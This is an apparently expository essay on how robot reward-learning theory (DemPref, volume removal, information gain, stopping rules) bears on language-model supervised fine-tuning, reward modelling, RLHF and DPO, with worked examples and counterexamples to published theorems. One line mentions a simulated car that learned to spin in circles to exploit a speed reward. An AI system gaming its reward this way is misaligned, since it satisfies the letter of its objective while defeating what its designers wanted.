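# Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization: what robot reward-learning theory predicts for language models

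## Background: two kinds of human feedback and two stages of training

Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization is a standard way to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses. In preference optimization, they train it further on judgments of which of two responses is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists these among the three main methods of post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

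Robotics researchers also used both demonstrations and comparisons. They reasoned that demonstrations quickly rule out most possibilities for what a person might want, and comparisons then settle the details. Language-model developers usually give more practical reasons for the order of their training stages. For example, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites more stable training and better overall performance. It is not obvious that the roboticists' explanation also holds for language models.

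### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is an example of the wanted behavior. A comparison is a judgment of which of two behaviors is better.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes people using a joystick to try to steer a robot arm smoothly to a pad while avoiding an obstacle. One of them had extensive experience of controlling robots, but his demonstration was still choppy and stopped short of the pad. The arm has more joints than the joystick has directions of movement, so the recording reflects partly what he wanted and partly what the joystick allowed. To give a comparison instead, a person watches two movements generated by the robot's software and picks one. This takes no skill with a joystick, and the choice is easy if one movement gets much closer to the pad, even if neither is good.

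For a language model, suppose a user types that she has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. A demonstration here is a full reply that a person writes to show what the assistant should produce. For a comparison, the person reads two generated replies and marks the better one. In Lambert's example, one reply is blunt (practice the slides, get some sleep, stop overthinking it), while the other is warmer, acknowledging the stress and suggesting one quick practice run. Most people could say which they prefer, though many would struggle to write either. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) likewise note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that annotators are often better at choosing than at writing.

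Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations for robots. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, while a demonstration singles out one path from all those the robot could have taken. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Besides being more accurate, comparisons let the researcher decide what to ask. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) makes this distinction, treating demonstrations as passively collected data and comparisons as actively elicited data.

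Only some of the reasons for distrusting robot demonstrations apply to language. The main one does not, because writers don't have to work through anything like a clumsy joystick. But writing well is still hard, and people may not want a machine to do what they would do themselves. Palan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did not want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they do.

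### Policies, trajectories and rewards

For the arm, a state is roughly where the joints are and how fast they are moving, and an action is a motor command. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The system chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A reward function gives every trajectory a number, higher when the trajectory is closer to what the person wants.

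Engineers can write a reward function by hand, but this goes wrong easily. Palan and colleagues mention a simulated car whose reward function encouraged high speed, and which learned to spin rapidly in circles instead of driving down the road. Hence the interest in learning the reward function from people, and for that one needs a model of how people's choices depend on it. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

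P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the path that ends near the pad has a reward of 3 and the other path has a reward of 1. The person picks the better path with probability σ(3 − 1) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88, or about 88% of the time. If the rewards were equal, the person would pick each path half the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, and no number of comparisons can determine the zero point of the scale. Ibarz and colleagues liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

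The model allows for error in people's choices, which is necessary because human judgments vary. The labelers hired for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Roboticists often multiply the rewards by a rationality coefficient α, which represents how reliably a person's choices follow their reward function. At α = 2, the person in the example picks the better path 98% of the time, and at α = 0 she picks it half the time. The language-model formulas below omit α, which is the same as setting it to 1.

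*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a comparison as a choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a choice from all possible trajectories. In both cases, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward, so a roboticist can use both kinds of data to estimate a single reward function.

### The language-model pipeline, step by step

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The pipeline starts from a pretrained model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert's illustration is the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which such a model might respond with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning changes that. Developers collect prompts with demonstrated responses and adjust the model to lower the loss

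L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y, and E is the average over the demonstrations. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is a product of token probabilities. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.36 and contributes −log 0.36 ≈ 1.02 to the loss. Training pushes that number down. The loss contains no information about which other responses would have been nearly as good, or terrible.

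Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r(x, y). Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by removing its last layer and training it to output a score. The SFT model generates two or more responses to each prompt, and people judge them. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

L_R = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

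This loss again uses the Bradley-Terry model, so it is low when the reward model gives high probability to the choices people made. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen option 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen option 2 points below.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores. Reinforcement learning here means that the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process would drift toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference policy π_ref and maximize

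E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. We can estimate it by drawing many responses from the new policy, dividing each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities. The penalty strength β sets how large the penalty is per unit of divergence.

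Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Giving the better one 90% of the time raises the average reward by 0.8 and produces a divergence of 0.37 from the reference policy. The penalty is β times the divergence, so this shift improves the objective at β = 1 but worsens it at β = 3, where the penalty is about 1.1.

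The measure is also lopsided. Abandoning one of those two responses altogether brings the divergence only to 0.69, while giving 90% of the probability to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million brings it to about 12. So the penalty is fairly small when the policy drops things the SFT model does, and very large when it takes up things the SFT model almost never does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately, and it keeps the responses varied.

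The reward model and the reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though many writers use the name for the whole pipeline, including SFT.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalized objective above has an exact solution, and one can read that solution backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward function, then the reward of a response must equal β times the log of the ratio between its probability under that policy and its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss in which the policy itself is the only unknown:

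L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))]

At the start of training the two policies are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 50–50. To express the 88% preference from before at β = 0.1, the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one has to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the whole change falls on a preferred response of 200 tokens, the increase is about 10% per token. At β = 1, the relative probability only has to grow by a factor of 7.4.

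The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, if the rejected response's probability falls more. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO. DPO depends on the reference policy as much as RLHF does. When the SFT model that produced the compared responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so training still starts with imitation.

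### One problem in two vocabularies

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use the same notation for robot control and text generation in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, and translating between the two is mostly straightforward.

| Concept | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Arm at rest, pad and obstacle in place | Prompt |
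| Action | Motor command | Next token |
| Change of state | Physics | The new token joins the text |
| Trajectory | Path of the arm | Response (strictly, the prompt plus the response) |
| Learning a policy from demonstrations | Behavior cloning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Learning a reward from comparisons | Preference-based reward learning | Reward modeling |

One can also treat the whole response as a single action, as Ouyang and colleagues do. The language model receives a prompt and generates a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

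Some known results carry over with the translation. Behavior cloning trains a policy only on states that the demonstrator visited. One mistake can lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar restate the standard bound, in which the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε for an error rate of ε per step. If an expert instead labels the states that the learner reaches, the bound grows only as Tε. This is one argument for collecting feedback on a model's own output, although it concerns expert corrections rather than comparisons.

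The work on games and robots came first. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games. They cloned the demonstrations and then learned a reward from the comparisons, an order close to today's language pipeline. Palan and colleagues did the same for robots in 2019 with DemPref, which turns demonstrations into a belief about the reward function and refines it with comparisons it selects. The language pipeline took its best-known form in 2022 with InstructGPT.

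DemPref and the language pipeline both start with demonstrations and go on to comparisons, but they do different things with the demonstrations. In DemPref these become a probability distribution over reward functions. SFT produces a policy and no reward function at all. Whether the robotics theory predicts anything about language models therefore depends on three questions:

1. What does the fine-tuned model contribute as a prior? It enters the later steps as the reference policy, as the source of the responses that people compare, and as the starting point for training both the final policy and, often, the reward model. None of these is a belief about rewards in DemPref's sense, though the reference policy might do the work of one.
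2. Is sampling comparisons from the current model a good way to choose questions? DemPref searches for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative. The basic language pipeline samples responses from the model and has people judge those.
3. Do the two signals complement each other in language models as they did in robots? Li and colleagues object that the usual reward model learns from comparisons alone, so whatever the demonstrations reveal about people's preferences never reaches it. Their alternative is joint training, which fits one reward function to both kinds of data.

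## Robotics theory: demonstrations set a belief and comparisons refine it

DemPref, a method by Palan and colleagues, treats a person's reward function as unknown and represents how plausible each candidate is with a belief, a probability distribution over reward functions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* replaced DemPref's method for choosing questions and added three theorems. Two of them, on when to use demonstrations and when to stop asking questions, hold less generally than the paper claims.

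### From demonstrations to a belief

An engineer first chooses features, which are measurements of a whole trajectory. For a car they might be its speed, its heading, its distance from the middle of the lane and its smallest distance to another vehicle. Write Φ(ξ) for the features of a trajectory ξ. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The engineer knows the features but not their weights ω, so learning what the person wants means learning a short list of numbers. DemPref limits the scale of the weights by considering only those with ω₁² + ω₂² + … ≤ 1. Palan and colleagues treat all of these weights as equally likely before any data come in.

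The method needs this big simplification. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that computing a full belief becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, which in practice excludes deep neural networks.

DemPref treats a demonstration as a noisy choice from all possible trajectories, so Bayes' rule gives the following belief after a set of demonstrations ξᴰ:

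b₀(ω) ∝ P(ω) · exp(α ω · Σ Φ(ξᴰ))

Here P(ω) is the starting distribution and the sum runs over the demonstrations. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. The rationality coefficient α (β^D in the DemPref papers) sets how much weight the demonstrations get. At α = 0 they have no effect, and at a high α the learner treats them as nearly perfect.

Suppose there are only two candidates, ω = (1, 0), where the person cares only about getting the arm to the pad, and ω = (0, 1), where she cares only about staying clear of the obstacle. She gives one demonstration that scores 4 on reaching the pad and 1 on clearance. At α = 0.5, the candidates get weights of e² ≈ 7.4 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.6. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the belief is 82% for the pad and 18% for clearance.

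The exact probability of a demonstration is exp(α ω · Φ(ξᴰ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over every trajectory the robot could have taken. The published formula leaves out that sum, which can skew the belief about ω because the sum depends on ω. For example, if every possible trajectory scores 5 on some feature, demonstrations provide no information about that feature's weight, and in the exact calculation the 5s cancel. Without the sum, at α = 0.2, a weight of 1 comes out e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a weight of −1.

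Even so, one demonstration can replace many comparisons. If it leaves only one in a thousand candidate reward functions plausible, it provides about ten bits of information. A two-way comparison provides at most one bit, so the demonstration replaces at least ten comparisons, or at least nineteen if people's answers are only 90% accurate.

### Updating the belief after an answer

Next the learner shows the person a set of trajectories Q, usually two, and she picks one. Call her answer q. The learner multiplies the plausibility of each ω by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer:

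b_new(ω) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) · b_old(ω)

P(q | Q, ω) comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The update assumes that each answer depends only on ω and the options presented, not on the person's earlier answers.

After the demonstration above, the belief is 82% for the pad and 18% for clearance. The person then compares a path that scores 3 on reaching the pad and 1 on clearance with a path that scores 1 and 3, and she picks the path with more clearance. Someone who cares only about the pad would make this choice 12% of the time, and someone who cares only about clearance would make it 88% of the time. This one answer moves the belief to 38% for the pad and 62% for clearance, reversing which goal the demonstration had made more likely.

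Suppose instead that she had given three demonstrations with the same features. The exponent triples, so the belief starts at 99% for the pad. The same answer lowers it only to 92%, and it takes three such answers to put clearance ahead. This confidence would make sense if the three demonstrations were independent. But if all three came out the same way because the joystick makes clearance hard to control, the extra two add almost no evidence, but the formula still gives them full weight.

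### Choosing questions by volume removal

DemPref chooses questions greedily, picking each one as if it were the last. Ideally it would plan a whole tree of questions, with each depending on the answers so far, but that problem is NP-hard in general, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

Palan and colleagues picked questions by volume removal. The belief spreads a total weight of 1 over the candidates. After an answer, the learner multiplies the weight at each ω by the probability of that answer given ω, which reduces the total weight. Volume removal selects the question with the largest expected reduction. If the learner expects the person to pick the first of two paths with probability p, the expected reduction is 2p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.5, when p = 0.5. With K options, the maximum is 1 − 1/K, reached when all the answers are equally likely.

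An unpredictable answer can still be uninformative. Theorem 1 states that a question with identical options is optimal under volume removal. Faced with two copies of the same path, people pick at random whatever their reward function, so p = 0.5 and the question gets the highest possible score. But every candidate reward function loses half its weight, so after rescaling the belief is the same as before and the question has wasted the person's time.

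Volume removal nevertheless worked in experiments. According to Bıyık, this was "not despite the local optima, but thanks to them". The computer searches for the best question step by step and usually stops at a local optimum before it reaches the useless one, often at an informative question. Offering an "about equal" button also helps. In DemPref's model of that button, people facing identical paths press it 46% of the time and pick each path 27% of the time. Because the answers are no longer equally likely, the useless question scores 0.642, slightly below the three-answer maximum of 0.667, and is no longer optimal.

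The step-by-step search sometimes stops at a question where both paths are bad. Palan and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the demonstration as a third option, which they call iterated correction. The person ranks all three paths, and the winner replaces the demonstration in the next question, so there is always at least one reasonable path to choose. Asking for a ranking rather than a favorite also raises the maximum information per answer from 1.58 bits to 2.58, because three paths have six possible rankings.

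### Choosing questions by information gain

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* replaces volume removal with information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about ω. Uncertainty here means entropy, written H and measured in bits. For a two-way answer with probabilities p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p = 0.5, 0.469 when p = 0.9, and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question Q under the belief b is

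I(ω; q | Q, b) = H(q | Q, b) − E_ω[H(q | Q, ω)]

H(q | Q, b) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The term after the minus sign represents the person's own indecision, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her reward function, averaged over the belief. If she answers at random, both terms are 1 bit and the question scores zero. The question with identical paths therefore goes from the best possible score to the worst.

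In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car has to learn how fast its passenger wants to merge, and any speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely at first. One possible question is whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph. This splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. Asking about 22 and 28 mph splits the range at the same point, and most people would have an answer. Volume removal gives the two questions the same score, while information gain strongly favors the one about 22 and 28 mph.

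Choosing questions for the information they provide favors easy ones without a separate bonus. Both rules average over a sample of candidate weights drawn from the belief, so they require computation of the same order.

The subtraction depends on the accuracy of the model of the person, though. If she finds a question harder than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the learner will overrate that question. Information gain also rewards telling two sets of weights apart even when they lead to the same behavior. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) treats information gain as a special case of a broader rule, in which the designer supplies a function that compares pairs of reward functions and so decides which differences count.

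### Why demonstrations should come first

Theorem 2 states that a learner gets at least as much information by using demonstrations before it chooses comparisons as by using the demonstrations afterwards. The paper extends this to any data the learner passively receives and any data it actively seeks.

A small example shows how this works. Four reward functions, A to D, are equally likely at first, and they differ in two respects:

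| | Arm may pass close to the obstacle | Arm should stay well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Arm should move fast | A | B |
| Arm should move slowly | C | D |

The person gives one demonstration, which is evidence about whether she wants speed but not about clearance. The learner may also ask her one question, about either speed or clearance. The demonstration and the answer to either question are each 90% accurate, so each alone gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information.

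Suppose the demonstration comes first and points to speed, leaving the learner 90% sure that the person's reward function is A or B. If the learner asked about speed, it would expect the answer "fast" 82% of the time. That answer has an entropy of 0.680 bits, but 0.469 bits are due to randomness in how the person answers, so the question would provide only 0.211 bits of information about the reward function. A question about clearance would still provide 0.531 bits, so the learner asks about clearance.

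If the learner has to ask its question before seeing a demonstration, it has no reason to favor either question. It may well ask about speed, and the demonstration then provides largely the same information as the answer.

| Order | First signal | Second signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, then clearance question | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.062 bits |
| Speed question, then demonstration | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.742 bits |
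| Clearance question, then demonstration | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.062 bits |

The loss can occur without an unlucky coin toss. If answers about speed were 91% accurate, a learner that asked first would always ask about speed and end up with 0.757 bits.

The order of the data makes no difference in itself. Write D for the demonstrations and I(ω; D) for the information they give about ω. If the learner has fixed its question in advance, then

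I(ω; D, q) = I(ω; D) + I(ω; q | D) = I(ω; q) + I(ω; D | q)

and the total is the same either way. The theorem is only about which questions the learner asks. Accordingly, the advantage disappears if the learner can afford both questions, because it then collects 1.273 bits in either order. DemPref's own simulations found a consistent but small advantage for demonstrations first, which fits this.

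Theorem 2 is easy to prove for a single question. The demonstrations contribute I(ω; D) in either order. A learner that has already seen them picks the question with the highest remaining value, so a learner that asks before seeing them can't pick a better one. Starting with demonstrations is therefore at least as good.

### Why the proof fails for a series of questions

When the learner asks several questions, the published proof applies the same inequality to the whole series at once. This step would be valid if the learner planned the best possible series, but DemPref picks the best next question each time, which doesn't guarantee the best series.

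The same four reward functions provide a counterexample. Suppose now that people answer without error and that the learner may ask two questions. It can ask about speed, about clearance, or about whether the person has one particular reward function. To ask about reward function A, for example, it offers a pair of paths where only people with A prefer the first. The demonstration now gives two independent hints, one about speed and one about clearance, each 70% accurate.

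If the learner asks questions before seeing the demonstration, a question about speed or clearance provides 1 bit of information, while a question that singles out one reward function provides only 0.811 bits on average. The learner therefore asks about speed and clearance, in either order. The two answers provide 2 bits and identify the reward function exactly, so the demonstration adds no information.

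If the demonstration comes first and points to A, the belief is 49% A, 21% B, 21% C and 9% D, and the demonstration has contributed 0.237 bits. The greedy learner then asks "A or not?", because that question splits the belief almost evenly and would yield nearly 1 bit, while the questions about speed and clearance would yield 0.881 each. About half the time the answer is no, which leaves three candidates that one more question cannot always separate. On average the two questions yield 1.498 bits, which brings the total to 1.736, less than the learner would have gained by asking before it saw the demonstration.

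The case is contrived, and a third question would close the gap, so it gives little reason to put comparisons first in general. But it shows that Theorem 2, which holds for one question, does not always hold for multiple questions chosen greedily.

Shortly after the proof, the paper notes that greedily maximizing information gain comes with no guarantee, and Bıyık's thesis repeats both. Guarantees for greedy methods usually rest on diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) considers learners that always pick the item with the highest expected benefit, given what they have observed so far. If an item's expected benefit never grows as observations come in, such a learner achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. Information gain lacks this property. For example, a learner might ask a person to choose between two fast paths that differ in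 clearance. People with reward function A clearly prefer one path and people with B the other, while people with C or D dislike both equally and pick at random. The expected information gain from this question is 0.5 bits at first, but it rises to 1 bit once the learner knows that the person wants speed, which rules out C and D.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) concludes that greedily maximizing information gain is not necessarily within any constant factor of the best strategy when questions depend on earlier answers. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) reports that for some problems a greedy learner can do exponentially badly, and worse than one that explores at random. Volume removal has a guarantee only for the amount of volume it removes, and Theorem 1 shows that this amount can have little to do with learning.

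### When the demonstrations are wrong

All these bits measure how sure the learner is, not whether it is right. In the example with 90% accuracy, suppose the engineer sets α too high, so that the demonstration leaves the learner 99% sure about speed instead of 90%. The expected information from the question about speed then falls from 0.211 bits to 0.025. If the demonstration was misleading, the learner will put off asking the question that could correct the mistake.

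Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a common way for this to happen. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may think carefully about keeping it away from the laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to people. The robot's belief then contains a spurious weight for distance to people, and the robot has to use its early questions to correct it.

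Their remedy is to trust the demonstrations on some features and ignore them on others. A statistical check on how much each feature varies identifies the ones the person neglected, and a large language model, given a description of the task, identifies the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, resets the neglected ones to complete uncertainty, and pushes the weights of the irrelevant ones toward zero. Choosing questions by information gain then directs them to the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there. In simulations with a robot arm, this corrected belief beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The robot can also explain to the person which features remain uncertain, and in a user study such explanations further improved what it learned.

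So it still makes sense to start with demonstrations, as long as the learner can roughly account for what they fail to show. DemPref does this with a single number, α, which applies equally to every feature.

### When to stop asking

Each question takes up a person's time. DemPref gives every question a cost c(Q), measured in bits so that one can subtract it from the information gain. The cost might reflect how long an answer takes, how hard the options are to interpret, or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The theory does not supply the exchange rate between minutes and bits, so the engineer has to choose it. According to Theorem 3, the learner should stop if and only if

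max over Q of [I(ω; q | Q, b) − c(Q)] < 0

In the original four-reward example, suppose the learner asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.3 bits of information from the answer. After the demonstration, the expected gain from the question about clearance is 0.531 bits, so the learner asks it. The expected gain from any further question about speed or clearance is 0.211 bits, so the learner stops.

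The theorem is clearly right that asking a question worth at least its cost does no harm on average. It also claims that when no single question is worth its cost, no series of questions is either. The proof of this second claim assumes that a question never becomes more valuable later. That is true when the learner fixes its questions in advance, but DemPref chooses each question based on the answers so far, and a question can then gain value, as in the earlier example of the pair of fast paths.

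Suppose the learner can ask about speed and get a correct answer 90% of the time, show two fast paths that differ in clearance, or show two slow paths that differ in clearance. Before any data, these questions would yield an expected 0.531, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, respectively. If each question carries a penalty of 0.6 bits, the learner stops at once under Theorem 3. But if it asked about speed first, showing the pair that matches the answer would then yield 0.9 bits. Together the two questions would yield 1.431 bits, more than their combined penalty of 1.2, so stopping at once is a mistake.

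Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove that a learner avoids this by stopping when the value of stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing, counting all the later questions it might ask. This rule is much harder to compute. When they trained a system to choose experiments and decide when to stop at the same time, it tended to learn to stop too early, so they had to force it to continue at first and gradually relax that requirement. DemPref's rule is an approximation that takes less computation. It can also stop too early, but it never continues when it should have stopped.

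### Five predictions

Theorems 2 and 3 are weaker than advertised, but the reasoning behind them still yields predictions that one can test on language models:

1. A few demonstrations save many comparisons. They rule out most candidates at once, while each comparison between two options contributes at most one bit.
2. Many poor demonstrations mislead. If they share the same fault, the learner becomes more confident in the fault with each one, and it then takes more comparisons to correct.
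3. Demonstrations improve the choice of questions. They should therefore help most when the learner uses them to decide what to ask and can ask only a little. With a fixed set of comparisons, a learner that makes full use of all its data should end up in the same place whichever comes first.
4. Good questions are uncertain to the learner and easy for the person. Sampling two responses from the current model is also a way of choosing a question, and it is a poor one if the responses are so similar that people can only guess.
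5. Questioning should stop when its cost exceeds its value. The value of further comparisons should eventually fall, although a learner that looks only one question ahead may stop too soon.

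## Theory of the correspondence: in what sense the fine-tuned model is a prior

In preference optimization, the best policy under the penalized objective has an exact formula with the same form as Bayes' rule. The SFT model takes the place of the prior, and the reward takes the place of the evidence. The fine-tuned model is therefore a prior over responses, whereas DemPref's prior is over reward functions, and several of the robotics predictions depend on having a prior over reward functions.

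### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Preference optimization looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_SFT(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

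π*(y) = π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z · π*(y) in place of the brackets gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the single best policy. This derivation follows Rafailov and colleagues.

For two responses, Z cancels and the formula becomes a statement about odds:

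π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_SFT(A) / π_SFT(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

In the earlier example, the two responses had rewards of 3 and 1, and the SFT model produced each one half the time. The best policy produces the better one 88% of the time at β = 1 and 66% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0.1, it produces the worse one about twice in a billion responses.

The best policy also depends on how often the SFT model gives the better response. If the SFT model gives it only one time in a thousand, the best policy at β = 1 still gives it less than 1% of the time. If the SFT model never gives it, the best policy won't either, whatever the reward.

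### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_SFT as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute directly. The mathematics is older than its use in language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is essentially the one that justifies variational inference in general.

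The factor exp(r/β) takes the place of evidence in the update, although nobody has observed it. Korbak and colleagues give a simple case in which the evidence is clear. Suppose a chatbot must never curse. Setting the probability of every response with a curse word to zero and rescaling the rest is ordinary conditioning on the response being clean, and it preserves the relative probabilities of the clean responses.

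A reward works like a softer filter on the SFT model's responses. Suppose a checker accepts each response y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. The accepted responses then follow π* exactly. If two responses have rewards of 3 and 1 and β = 1, the checker always accepts the first and accepts the second 13.5% of the time. From 500 draws of each, it keeps all 500 of the first and about 68 of the second, so 88% of what it keeps is the better response. The SFT model is the prior, and the checker's acceptance is the evidence. The acceptance probability is proportional to exp(r/β), which Fan (2026) calls a "pseudo-likelihood" in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

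Fan also proves that imitation can have the same target. A developer could draw responses from the SFT model, weight each by exp(r/β), and fine-tune on the weighted set. Preference optimization could therefore, in principle, be a second round of SFT on better-chosen data.

The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function and unlimited exploration. The penalty therefore makes a whole distribution the goal of training, as well as protecting against a faulty reward model.

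Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and that they had no explanation for a pattern in earlier RLHF experiments, where the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. Part of that pattern does follow from the formula. If the rewards of the SFT model's responses have a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy at any β gains exactly s · √(2 KL) in average reward. But real training runs only approximate π*, and the formula doesn't describe how the policy changes during training.

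### How DPO uses the same formula

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_SFT(y)) + β log Z

The DPO loss comes from this expression, and the β log Z term cancels. Two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Rewards can therefore be written in this form without loss of generality.

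A model trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, but only relative to its reference policy. If training at β = 0.1 raises a response's probability from 10% to 20%, the implied reward of that response is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. A response whose probability stays at 10% has an implied reward of zero.

Given the same comparisons and β, DPO reaches the same π* as training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, provided the DPO policy can assign any probability to any response. The SFT model sets the starting odds in both methods, so what follows applies to both.

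### Where the match with DemPref fails

DemPref's formula for demonstrations also contains an exponential of the reward, exp(α R(ξ)), but there it is used to infer the reward from a known demonstration ξ. With π*, the reward is already known and the goal is to find good responses. If the reference policy gives all responses equal probability, π* is the behavior of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, meaning a person whose probability of giving a response grows exponentially with its reward, with 1/β in place of α.

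The SFT policy does not record how much data supports its probabilities, which matters once data accumulate. Suppose 80 of 100 demonstrations show response A. The SFT model learns to give A 80% of the time, as it would if 80,000 of 100,000 demonstrations showed A. An estimate of how often people choose A would have a standard error of 4 percentage points in the first case and about 0.13 in the second.

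Two different beliefs can also produce the same policy. A learner that is certain people are indifferent between A and B would give A half the time. So would a learner that is certain everyone prefers the same one but has no idea which. Asking someone to compare A and B would teach the first learner nothing and the second a full bit. In Fan's idealized account of learning from examples in a prompt, a model's output approximates an average over many hypotheses about the task, weighted by their plausibility. Even if an SFT model computes such an average, its output probabilities don't reveal the individual hypotheses or their weights, so they aren't enough to calculate DemPref's information gain.

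The reward model doesn't fill this gap, because it is a single estimate. If A beats B in 1 of 4 comparisons, the best-fitting reward difference is log(1/3), or −1.10, and it is the same if A wins 1,000 of 4,000. The standard error is 1.15 in the first case, which leaves it unclear which response is better, and 0.04 in the second. Reinforcement learning uses −1.10 in both cases.

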